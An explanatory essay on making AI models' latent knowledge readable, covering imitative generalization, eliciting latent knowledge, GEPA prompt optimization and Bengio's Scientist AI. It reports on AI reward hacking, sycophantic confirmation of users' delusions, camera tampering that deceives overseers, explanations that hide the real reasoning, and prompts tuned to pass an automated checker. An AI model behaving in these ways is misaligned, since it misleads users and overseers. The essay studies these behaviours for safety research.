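An NLA writes a new description for every activation, whereas the bank's page of lending guidance is a shared latent. In 2020 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a way to learn such a text, which he called learning the prior. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him, explained a simpler version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

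The aim was to control how a predictor handles cases unlike its training data. Many rules usually fit the training data equally well, and which one a network learns depends on its architecture and training. Its tendency to learn some rules rather than others acts as a prior, meaning a weighting of how likely each rule is before any data is considered. This prior may not match what a person would find plausible.

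*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) explains why this could be dangerous in a system that has learned more than its overseers know. People can train such a system only on questions whose answers they can check. It might learn to answer truthfully or to give whatever answer people would find convincing. Both policies earn the same score in training because they differ only on questions that nobody can check. Christiano argued that the second policy may well be simpler, so a network might learn it instead.

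### Searching for the text

Let D be the labelled examples and z a candidate text. The method looks for the z that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every pair of input x and correct answer y in D. Prior(z) is how plausible a person finds the text before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that this person gives to the correct answer after reading the text and taking it as true. The person never has to study all the data, only to judge one case at a time.

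Even so, nobody could judge every case under every candidate text, so networks imitate the people:

1. People judge how plausible some candidate texts are, and how likely some answers would be if a given text were true. Networks learn to predict both kinds of judgement.
2. A search procedure uses these predictions to look for the text with the highest total.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge some of those as well, and the networks train on the new judgements.
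4. People read the winning text and use it to label a random sample of the new cases. A final network learns to imitate those labels and handles the rest.

Barnes expects people to find it hard to assign a number to a text's plausibility, so in practice they would say which of two texts is more plausible.

The final network trains on a random sample of the cases it will handle. People use the text to generalize from the old cases to the new ones.

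The network that predicts people's answers never learns from the correct labels. It has to predict what a person would say given the text, even when that person would be wrong. Training it on the correct labels would let information reach the predictions without going through the text.

The total matches Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. If the examples are independent once z is known, then

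P(z | D) = P(z) · Π P(y | x, z) / P(D).

Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum above. P(D) is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect which one has the highest score. That text is therefore the one that a person would consider most probable after reading every example and updating perfectly. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that Christiano wanted z to express a whole range of beliefs, which a single best guess does not. A text can do some of this by including uncertainty in its claims, for example that between 5% and 15% of applicants without a guarantor fail to repay.

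### Huskies on snow

Barnes's example is a set of dog photographs labelled by breed. Every husky in it stands on snow, but the network must also classify new photographs, in which some huskies stand on grass. The people available to label the new photographs know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. The network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that any photograph with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labelled photographs, but the second fails to identify huskies on grass.

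The numbers in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose people find the snow rule 15 nats less plausible than the wolf-like rule before seeing any photographs. A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so the snow rule starts out about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times less probable. If both rules fit the photographs equally well, the sums cancel and the wolf-like rule stays 15 nats ahead because of the prior, however many photographs there are.

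Now suppose that the snow rule fits slightly better, by 0.05 nats per photograph. This could happen if people following the verbal description sometimes confuse huskies with a similar breed that never appears on snow. They might give the correct label a probability of 0.90 with the description and 0.946 with the snow rule. After n photographs, the snow rule's lead is

−15 + 0.05n

which reaches zero at 300 photographs. From then on the method prefers the snow rule.

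The search also includes texts beyond these two rules, such as one that could describe the dog and add that huskies in this collection always stand on snow. Suppose people find this third text 4 nats less plausible than the plain description, and it fits the data as well as the snow rule does. The table shows each text's score relative to the plain description.

| Photographs | Snow rule | Description plus a note about the collection |
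|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | −4 |
| 100 | −10 | +1 |
| 300 | 0 | +11 |
| 1,000 | +35 | +46 |

The third text beats the snow rule at every size. People who read it and know that the new photographs come from elsewhere would ignore the grass and look at the dog. So the method can recover from a misleading pattern in the data, but only if the search finds a text that explains the pattern sensibly. Otherwise, more data of the same kind makes the wrong rule look better.

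### Why a pleasing explanation is not enough

One commenter asked Barnes how this differs from training an oracle to predict the future and explain its reasoning, with a reward for correct predictions and a penalty for explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing would force the oracle's explanations to match the reasoning it used. An oracle could recognise huskies by the snow but write about wolf-like features, and it would get the reward and avoid the penalty. People reading its explanation would have no warning that it would fail on photos taken on grass.

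Imitative generalization scores a text by how well people predict when they use it. A description of wolf-like features gets credit only for the huskies that people can recognise from it. The text is also less likely to become a private code than in an NLA, because its reader is a person, or a network trained to answer as a person would.

However, the search tries a huge number of texts on the network that imitates people, and it could find an odd one that makes the network predict good answers even though a person wouldn't understand it. Step 3 is meant to catch such texts by showing them to people and correcting the network.

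### Finding and storing what a network knows

Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and much of the difficulty is in what z should be. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights in whichever direction reduces the error, but words can't change by tiny amounts, so a search over long texts has no such direction to follow. Barnes suggests having people propose hypotheses about the breeds and training a model to imitate that process. The search would then cover ideas that people might have, a much smaller space than all possible strings of words, but it would miss good ideas that people wouldn't have.

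Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Most people learn to recognize a dog breed faster from a few photographs than from a page of description, and Barnes doubts that verbal rules could match this kind of unconscious recognition. Adding diagrams to the text would help with dogs, but it is much less clear what would help people follow instructions about protein folding, which they have no natural feel for.

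Christiano's first version of z, a few pages of background material, was also too small to hold everything that a large network learns from billions of examples. He proposed letting z grow into something like a library, with AI systems helping people to use it. They could help through debate, in which two models argue about the right answer, quoting short passages from the library, and a person judges. They could also help through amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones for AI assistants to answer. Somebody labelling a photograph of a dog would need only the passages about similar dogs.

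About a year later, Christiano had moved away from this idea. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he had come to think that z would have to reflect the structure of the trained network. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, similarly wrote in 2022 that z would probably end up being the weights. If they are right, a competitive z would be about as hard to read as the network it was supposed to replace.

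Even a good text might not make people as accurate as the network. Christiano noted that somebody who reads notes about the data may do worse than somebody who has practised on it for years. Predicting what a person would answer after reading a long text could also be harder to learn than predicting the answer directly, in which case the procedure would require more resources than ordinary training.

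### Judging a text too long to read

A person can use a library one passage at a time, but the method also needs Prior(z), the plausibility of the whole library. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes this as the harder problem. If a text contains 1,000 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the claims are either all true or all false, the chance is 99%. For a real text, the chance is somewhere in between and depends on how the claims are connected. Nobody can keep in mind all the connections among 1,000 claims.

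Irving hoped that judgements about small groups of claims might be enough. An example adapted from *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows how this can fail. Suppose someone rolls a four-sided die and makes three claims about the result: it is 1 or 2, it is 1 or 3, and it is 2 or 3. Any two of these claims are true together with probability 1/4, but all three can never be true together. If the third claim is instead "it is 1 or 4", any two are still true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. A judge who looked only at pairs could not tell the impossible set of claims from the possible one, and a dishonest debater could exploit this.

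The judge also can't safely assume that each claim depends on only a few others. A language model can turn "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" into "Ripe tomatoes are usually red" through a long series of small rewordings. Each sentence in the series is closely related to many sentences on either side, with no clear boundary between related and unrelated ones.

One reply is that the search only needs to compare versions of the text. A person then has to judge each edit rather than the whole text, and most edits affect only a small part of it. This helps when the edited claim has few connections to the rest, but changing a basic assumption could affect the plausibility of thousands of other claims.

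Another objection is that people are bad at assigning prior probabilities even to simple statements. Barnes answered that the judgement of people with AI help is the best available, and that people could adopt the network's prior if they trusted it more than their own. That seems right about the best case, but people might not recognise when the network's prior was better.

### Labelled networks and Microscope AI

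Barnes's other candidate for z is a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 responds to dog ears." The search would adjust the network's weights and the notes together. People would judge how plausible the combination is, then label new photographs by running the network and reading its annotated parts.

Barnes compares this with asking a blind person to label photographs. Using a text, the person would have to work through each image pixel by pixel, following instructions for calculating where the edges are. With an annotated network, they could read that the detectors for floppy ears and a fluffy coat are active. The low-level calculations could stay unreadable as long as their results had reliable names.

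Making the names reliable is again the hard part. If somebody labels the snow detector "husky", the annotated network predicts the training photographs just as well. Barnes relies on the prior to prevent such mislabeling. A person should find the label implausible when they see that the supposed husky detector takes input from a snow detector and none from ears, tail or coat. This works only if people can follow the connections well enough to notice.

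The idea is similar to Microscope AI, Chris Olah's proposal that researchers train a network, study what it has learned with interpretability tools, and use that knowledge themselves without ever deploying the network. Imitative generalization would search directly for something people can understand, rather than extract it from a finished network. Both need a human-readable form of what the network knows, and nobody has shown that one always exists. As a small piece of evidence, Barnes reports that using the OpenAI Microscope taught OpenAI's Clarity team a lot about telling dog breeds apart. The Microscope is a collection of images, built by the team, that illustrates what the neurons in several vision networks respond to.

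### When the machine's concepts are not ours

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, look for a training method that would work even in the worst case. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault against thieves. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the diamond is gone. To predict the video correctly, the system has to take the tampering into account, so in some sense it knows about the tampering, and the problem is to train it to report this.

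In their analysis, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the system and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which, and probabilities for each dependence. Imitative generalization then becomes a search over changes to the people's net. A model learns how people would predict the video after adopting a given change, and the search picks the change that leads to the best predictions. If this worked, people would understand the vault as well as the system does and could judge for themselves whether the diamond was safe.

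Their counterexample is a system whose basic concepts don't match any that people could acquire with the time and computation available. No change to the people's net would let them predict as well as the system, even with AI help. For example, the system's predictions might account for a kind of tampering that people cannot describe. This case is only a possibility, but that is enough to rule the method out as a general solution. The problem remains open, and Friedl et al. (2026) were still working on a precise definition of it in June 2026.

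Imitative generalization also still relies on a network to give the final answers. *Notes on Learning the Prior* warns that this network might have aims of its own and imitate people only while doing so served those aims. Testing the network on random cases limits its average error but not its worst error. If it gave a disastrous answer once in a million cases, a check of 10,000 cases would have about a 1% chance of including one.

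### Learning a prompt instead of weights

There was little experimental work on any of this until Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested a related method in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. A reader of their post pointed out its resemblance to Christiano's scheme, though they weren't trying to carry that out. They wanted to see what a language model learns when its reward has a flaw. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to exploit the flaw, which researchers call reward hacking, and stores the learned behavior in its weights. Biddulph and Carroll instead changed only the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before every task.

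They used an optimizer called GEPA. A language model, the executor, attempts many training tasks with a starting prompt, and the reward function scores its answers. A second language model, the optimizer, reads the tasks, answers and scores, and writes a better prompt. GEPA repeats this and keeps the prompts that do best. The result is a shared latent z that maximises

Σ reward(x, executor's answer to x given z).

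Unlike Christiano's formula, this has no term for the prior. The prompts are readable only because the optimizer normally writes ordinary English. A language model, not a person, reads the prompts, so they may work for reasons a person wouldn't guess.

Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards.

| Name | Task | What the reward encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions, half of which include a hint towards a wrong answer | Following the hint whenever there is one |
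| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to users who hold false or speculative beliefs | Agreeing with users who have followed AI advice uncritically, and correcting sceptical ones |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, as in rock, roll, dice, then criticise the result | Insisting that every link is sound, because the grader reads the criticism |

The researchers compared models using GEPA prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning that exploited the flaw about as often. For GEPA, they checked whether the prompt described the exploit, and for reinforcement learning, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit in what they call a significant majority of cases. The trained models' reasoning disclosed it less consistently. This was true in all three tasks.

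The clearest prompt came from Targeted Sycophancy. It told the executor to look through its record of the user's past conversations. If the user consulted doctors or lawyers and checked facts, the executor was to debunk the user's delusion. If the user acted on advice "without review", the executor was to confirm the delusion with talk of surveillance and quantum technology. The trained models sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they didn't share the delusion, but very rarely mentioned that their answer depended on how trusting the user was.

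The comparison somewhat favours prompts because the researchers chose exploits that need no written reasoning, so a chain of thought can easily omit them. In programming tasks, where cheating usually takes some planning, they expect the written reasoning to disclose it more often. Even there, prompts have the practical advantage that an engineer can read a single prompt before anyone uses the model. Reasoning appears only as each case comes up, and a rare kind of case may not come up during testing.

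The prompts also revealed parts of the reward that were not flaws. In Targeted Sycophancy, they often included an instruction to refer sceptical users to mental health professionals, and the reward function did give a point for suggesting that these users talk to a human. Engineers could therefore use GEPA to inspect a reward function before training a model on it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses GEPA prompts similarly, to see which clues groups of agents had learned to rely on.

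### Deleting the bad instructions

If the exploit is in the prompt, someone can remove it. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the instructions that described exploitation and leave the rest. The models then exploited the flaw less often, scoring lower on the flawed reward and higher on the researchers' measure of what they really wanted. In one shortened Targeted Sycophancy prompt, the only instructions left were to explain that there is no scientific evidence, to cite psychology and stress, and to give professional-sounding advice such as seeking therapy.

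The text is a latent variable shared by all the model's predictions, so one edit to it changes the model's behaviour in every case. An engineer who deletes a bad line from the lending guidance fixes the decisions for all applicants, whereas a loan officer who corrects "missed a payment" fixes the decision for only one. Making the equivalent change to a trained model would require finding the flaw among billions of weights or retraining the model.

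Sometimes the deletion missed text that indirectly encouraged exploitation. In the exam task, one kind of hint was a fake program that appeared to check the model's answer against a particular option. After the deletion, a prompt might still describe the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". That sentence made the model copy the program's answer more often, even though it doesn't tell the model to cheat. In the sycophancy task, an instruction to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model confirm delusions, since those words fit better in a reply that agrees with the user. In these cases, the deletion reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

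Biddulph and Carroll think that a careful person would probably notice such lines, which is plausible for these two. *GEPA* (2025) gives a more worrying example, in which the reward was reversed so that the optimizer looked for prompts that made a model fail. The prompts could add irrelevant trivia, but they could not contradict the task and had to keep all the information needed to solve it. The final prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's score on 30 competition maths problems from 76% to 10%. A person could read that whole prompt without realizing it would do so much damage, so being able to read a text doesn't guarantee being able to predict its effect on a language model. A text like this would have no special power in Christiano's scheme, where z has to help a person predict.

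### What the prompt leaves out

An optimized prompt describes only what changes the executor's behaviour. If the executor already exploits a flaw without being told to, the optimizer gains nothing by describing it. In an early version of Word Chain, the task asked for a ruthlessly critical review, but the model often wrote no criticism, even with the starting prompt. The researchers had to reword the task to ask for as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid before GEPA had anything to learn. The executor's existing behaviour is a side channel, like the one a pre-trained decision step would give the bank. An engineer who wants to find every exploit would need an executor that doesn't already use them, which may be hard to find because today's models have usually been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

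In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. This may be partly because some strategies are hard to put into words, as Barnes feared for dog breeds. The search method may also contribute, since GEPA makes a few large changes while reinforcement learning makes many small ones. These tasks reward exploitation, so a lower score isn't bad in itself, but a developer would expect a similar gap on tasks where the reward is sound.

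Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by showing the optimizer examples from a teacher, a model already trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. This helped even when they withheld the teacher's written reasoning, so the method could work for a teacher whose reasoning is unreadable. The resulting prompt can also describe what the teacher has learned, but it is only a surrogate for the teacher, and the difference in reward shows that it misses something. One reader suggested comparing the activations of the trained model with those of the prompted one and using a sparse autoencoder to describe the difference.

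Harder tasks seem to need longer prompts. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) applied GEPA to an agent that does technical work on the command line. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first phase of optimization and 195 after the second. Much of the added text was lessons for individual tasks, with exact file paths, error messages and fixes. One lesson listed the phrases that the automated checker looks for in the output of a statistics program. An engineer can see at once that this line is about passing the test. A person estimating Prior(z) would probably find such lines implausible as general advice, but GEPA has no term that penalizes them.

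## A predictor whose hidden variables are statements

In the Scientist AI proposal, the readable latents are statements about the world, and the system gives each one a probability. A GEPA prompt, by contrast, consists mostly of instructions, which are neither true nor false. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to build Scientist AI, which is meant to predict well without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and gives a formal argument that it would be safe.

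The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with a probability of 0.05. Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior Pₙ(y | x), the probability a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from a broad prior and updating on all n training records. Nobody could calculate this exactly, so Q only approximates it.

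The Predictor can answer a query directly, as any neural network would. Alternatively, a second model, the Explainer, first proposes a few unobserved statements that would help explain the query. The Predictor, not the Explainer, then supplies the probabilities that these statements are true, and the system combines them into an answer.

### One query, step by step

All the probabilities in this example are invented. A bank asks whether an applicant will repay her loan. The context includes a letter in which her employer wrote that she has a permanent job. The Explainer proposes two latent statements:

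- A: she has a permanent job.
- B: her employer will close within a year.

The Predictor gives A a probability of 0.8. It gives B a probability of 0.1 if A is true and 0.4 if A is false, because struggling firms offer fewer permanent jobs. It then estimates the chance of repayment in each of the four possible cases.

| Permanent job | Employer closes | Probability of this case | Chance of repayment | Product |
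|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.684 |
| yes | yes | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.048 |
| no | no | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.084 |
| no | yes | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 |

The products add up to the answer, 0.856. In symbols,

Q(y | x) = Σ Q(A, B | x) · Q(y | x, A, B)

where the sum runs over the four cases.

Suppose a loan officer learns that A is false. Only the last two rows remain, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the answer falls to 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.62. Taking A as false also raises the probability of B from 0.16 to 0.4, whereas correcting one concept in a concept bottleneck model leaves the others unchanged. If the probability of B had stayed at 0.16, the answer would have been about 0.67.

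Twenty statements would have over a million combinations of truth values, so the system draws truth values at random, using the Predictor's probabilities, and averages the answers over many draws. Each draw makes a statement either true or false, which leaves less room for the leakage that graded concept scores allow.

### Being true and being asserted

Most text contains claims that may be wrong, and a model trained to continue text learns what people would write. Bengio and colleagues want to convert every training record into something that is certainly true, a process they call contextualization. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed programs become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said something, where and when.

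For example, the Flat Earth Society has stated that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². It is accurate to record that the society said this, even though the claim is false. The claim becomes a latent statement, and the Predictor can give it a very low probability because it conflicts with so much other evidence.

Outside science and mathematics, few records would be in factual form, so the Predictor would get little training in judging facts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Explainer to include the truth of a claim among its latent statements whenever a query involves somebody asserting that claim. In the loan example, the Explainer had to include A because of the employer's letter. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explained that this forces the model to commit to an answer on whether a claim was true, as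 well as whether somebody made it.

The paper gives requirements for contextualization but no algorithm. A program that mislabelled a rumour as a measurement would train the Predictor on a false fact.

### Why compression should favour facts

The rule puts the statement "x is true" into the model, but it doesn't ensure that those words have their ordinary meaning there. Bengio and colleagues rely on compression to do that. Their prior favours short explanations, and one fact can explain many assertions.

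Suppose 100 sources all report that a bridge is closed. If a model has no common explanation for the reports and treats each source as equally likely to report the bridge open or closed, encoding the reports takes 100 bits. If the model has a latent statement "the bridge is closed", and sources are right 95% of the time, it needs one bit for the statement and about 0.07 bits per report, or about 8.4 bits in total. Even if describing the link between closures and reports took another 20 bits, this encoding would be much shorter.

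An earlier paper on the proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), predicts that the same preference will make the system's theories readable, because scientists' explanations are also compact. But the system may develop concepts that people lack, as in the counterexample to imitative generalization.

A rival explanation, that people believe the bridge is closed, also uses a single latent and accounts for the 100 reports equally well. The two explanations make different predictions only about other evidence on the bridge. Suppose traffic counters check 1,000 such claims and contradict 20 that everyone believed. If "closed" means "believed to be closed" in a model, and the model therefore gives each of those 20 counter readings a 1% chance, it needs about 133 bits to encode them. A model that uses the ordinary meaning can save most of those bits.

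Bengio and colleagues expect many such constraints, including measurements, translations, paraphrases and contradictions, to keep a statement's meaning fixed. They call this semantic anchoring. They also point out that the same words name both the latent fact and the content of the claim, so sharing one representation between them saves space.

### Where nothing checks the meaning

No instrument can check some statements, such as those about a person's private intentions. A model could use "x is true" in its ordinary sense wherever measurements exist, and to mean "people believe x" everywhere else. This hybrid interpretation would fit every record as well as the ordinary one.

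One reply is that a hidden second meaning makes the model longer, so the model would have to explain more to justify the extra length. If the hybrid took 30 more bits to describe, a prior that halves with each bit would make it about a billion times less likely. But nobody knows the real figure, and it might be small. The Predictor already has to model people's beliefs to predict what they write, so the hybrid only needs a rule for when to use that model. Christiano worried that giving convincing answers might be simpler than giving true ones, and the compression argument doesn't rule this out.

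When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this one. He said he had arguments for why the meanings of the latent statements wouldn't drift, but he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing for drift by comparing those meanings with the ones an ordinary language model assigns to the same statements. The 2026 paper proposes other tests, using paraphrases, contradictions, and pairs of statements that differ only in whether they assert a claim or attribute it to someone.

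Such tests would catch a Predictor that treats "x" and "somebody said x" alike. They might miss one that treats "x" as "well-informed people believe x", because those beliefs also stay the same under paraphrase and rarely contradict each other. To catch it, testers would need cases where well-informed people are wrong and the testers know the truth.

### What "accurate" means and what the paper proves

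Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor accurate if its probabilities approach the posterior Pₙ and it satisfies semantic coverage and epistemic caution. Semantic coverage means that the Predictor doesn't confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data justify this. Epistemic caution means that with more training the Predictor almost never becomes confident where the posterior is not.

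With a margin of 0.1, the Predictor fails to be cautious exactly when it answers above 0.95 and the posterior is below 0.90, or answers below 0.05 and the posterior is above 0.10. An answer of 0.97 therefore fails if the posterior is 0.85. An answer of 0.94 passes even if the posterior is 0.5, although it is far from the target.

An accurate Predictor can still be wrong about the world. If the data mislead a perfect reasoner, the posterior is wrong and the Predictor reproduces the error.

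The proof of caution assumes that, as training continues, the gap between Q and Pₙ shrinks towards zero on nearly all the queries that users will ask. Most of the difficulty is in this assumption. Every failure at a margin of 0.1 requires a gap of more than 0.05, so failures become rare as the gap shrinks.

A second proof shows that, for statements whose truth follows from the observations, the Predictor's probabilities approach those of a posterior with unlimited data, given enough data and computation. This result requires informative data and a training objective whose only minimum is Pₙ. The framework also requires that at least one of the world models it considers is correct. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft note on an earlier result by Bengio and others, treats this last requirement as a basic limit of such guarantees.

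Most important questions, such as whether an action will cause harm, have no answer that follows from the data. The paper therefore considers whether Pₙ lies within some range, say between 0.90 and 0.95, which is a definite mathematical question. This deals with uncertainty about harm, but it doesn't ensure that the Predictor understands "harm" as people do.

The paper concludes that the Predictor is accurate, but labels this a claim rather than a theorem. The claim depends on the assumption that enough data and computation will produce semantic coverage, which the authors support with informal arguments. They also assume, without proof, that factual latents will dominate the best explanations.

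### Answering without the statements

The design lets the Predictor answer directly, without the Explainer. Even when it uses the Explainer, the latent statements aren't necessarily a bottleneck. In the loan calculation, the Predictor also had the whole application, x, as a side channel, so the applicant's address could have affected all four rows. The Explainer may also propose a structure that specifies which statements depend on which. If that structure made repayment depend only on A and B, they would form a bottleneck, but the definition doesn't require the Explainer to propose a structure.

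Bengio and colleagues rely on consistency instead. If the Predictor directly assigned a probability of 0.60 while its probabilities for the four cases implied 0.856, the training objective would penalise the disagreement. They argue that a plausible-looking explanation that doesn't support its conclusion would break the rules of probability in this way.

Passing this test doesn't show that a statement explains the prediction, because a perfectly consistent Predictor gets the same answer whichever statements the Explainer proposes. Suppose the Explainer had offered only "she owns a cat", and the Predictor put her chance of repayment at 0.856 whether or not she owned one. The numbers would be consistent, but the explanation would be worthless. A reader can detect this by checking whether the answer changes when the statement is taken as false. Statement A does change the answer, which is 0.915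 when A is true and 0.62 when it is false. That shows how the Predictor responds to A, but not what its network computes when it answers directly.

The authors accept that the network may hold beliefs it can't put into words, and they don't claim to have solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio thinks safety doesn't require a full solution. The system may say "unknown" about something it knows, but with enough data and computation people could trust its confident answers. An operator could then refuse any action the Predictor doesn't confidently rate as low-risk. This protects against the Predictor withholding what it knows, but not against it misreading a question and answering confidently.

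### From honest answers to a safety bound

In the full design, a guardrail asks the Predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor is dangerous if its answers would still raise that chance beyond a set limit. Bengio and colleagues prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R.

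R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof only adds up the groups, so the safety case depends on C and R both being small. The paper argues that C should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, a property it calls consequence-invariance, and that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. It also says that neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

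In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a Predictor that read "severe harm" as "harm that users complain about" could make all 10,000 errors because of that one misunderstanding. If 1% of Predictors had it, R would be at least 1%.

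The authors note that their theorem doesn't assume independence, and that a systematic change of meaning in a harmful direction would be dangerous. They expect such a change to be rare because training doesn't favour harm, but training might still produce one by favouring what people notice or believe over what is true. The safety bound therefore depends partly on the unproven argument about meaning.

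### Criticism and experiments

Critics have also questioned whether such a system would lack goals. A commenter on LessWrong's post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that a powerful hypothesis generator would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to persistent goals could arise wherever its model of the world was wrong. The 2026 paper accepts the first point, since the Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers. It replies to the second that the Predictor keeps no memory between queries and that training gives it no reason to steer events. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the same site, objects that the consequences of success haven't been thought through.

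Bengio told 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews on AI risk, that training an honest system requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. Nobody has published a test of a system with both changes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team proposes experiments to test those assumptions. In November 2026, the only experiment on LawZero's *Research* page tested whether existing language models can detect changes to their activations. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published the same month, described the system as still under construction.

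The paper suggests a first test that takes less compute, which is to train an existing language model further on contextualized data with the new objective. The authors wouldn't build the real Predictor this way, because a model trained on ordinary text has already learned to imitate people.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simple model that reads one statement and then completes another. If the first statement is true, the model assigns a higher probability to the correct completion of the second. If the first is false, it no longer favours the correct completion. Its activations also come to separate true statements from false ones. This supports the idea that a network can predict text better by tracking truth. But each question in this model has one fixed correct answer, so the result provides little evidence about falsehoods that nearly everyone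 believes, where the factual reading most needs support.

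## Whether people understand and correct such models better

Researchers who test readable models on people have to decide whether to measure how well people predict the model's output, notice errors in its inputs, or judge when to overrule it. People can do well on one measure and badly on another. A loan officer who has memorised the bank's eight-row table can tell what the predictor will decide for any three answers, but he may not notice that "missed a payment" is a clerical error, because that requires looking at the payment records. A colleague might catch the error without knowing the table. Either could still lend badly by overruling the predictor when it was right.

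### Apartment prices with and without the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, with help from a model that added up weighted features. The short version used two features, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The long version used six more, such as the maintenance fee. Some participants saw the weights (the clear condition) and others saw only the predicted price (the black-box condition).

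The two versions were about equally accurate and gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model. The formula is like the second step of a concept bottleneck model whose concepts are all correct.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250, one of which got no model. After ten practice apartments, the people with a model guessed what it would predict for a new apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

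People who saw the short formula guessed the model's prediction most accurately, and those who saw the long formula did worse than people who saw no formula. Showing people how a model works can therefore make its predictions harder to guess if there is too much to take in.

On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by copying it. But participants who saw the short formula did not follow the model's prices any more closely than those given a longer, hidden one. The short-formula group did rate their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale.

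The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The short formula adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which is far too much for a one-bedroom apartment. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. For the two-bathroom apartment, people with any model made larger errors than people with none, and those who saw the weights made the largest errors. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results.

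### Why seeing the weights made errors harder to catch

One possible reason people with the short formula were worse at catching the model's mistake is that they were good at predicting the model. They had just worked out its inflated price, and that number was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People with a black box often wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so the number on their screen was lower.

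In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, the people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the mistakes. The researchers also calculated the weight of advice,

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|,

which distinguishes people who moved towards the model from people who had agreed with it from the start. Somebody who says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. People gave no more weight to the short clear model than to the long black box.

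The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction. Those who saw the weights still did worse on the odd apartments, so the number on the screen can't fully explain this. Half also saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people who saw the weights and people who didn't no longer differed significantly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably distracted people from the apartment.

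The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking users for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until users want to see it. The warning worked well here partly because the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. In a real system, another program would have to detect unusual cases, and it would miss some.

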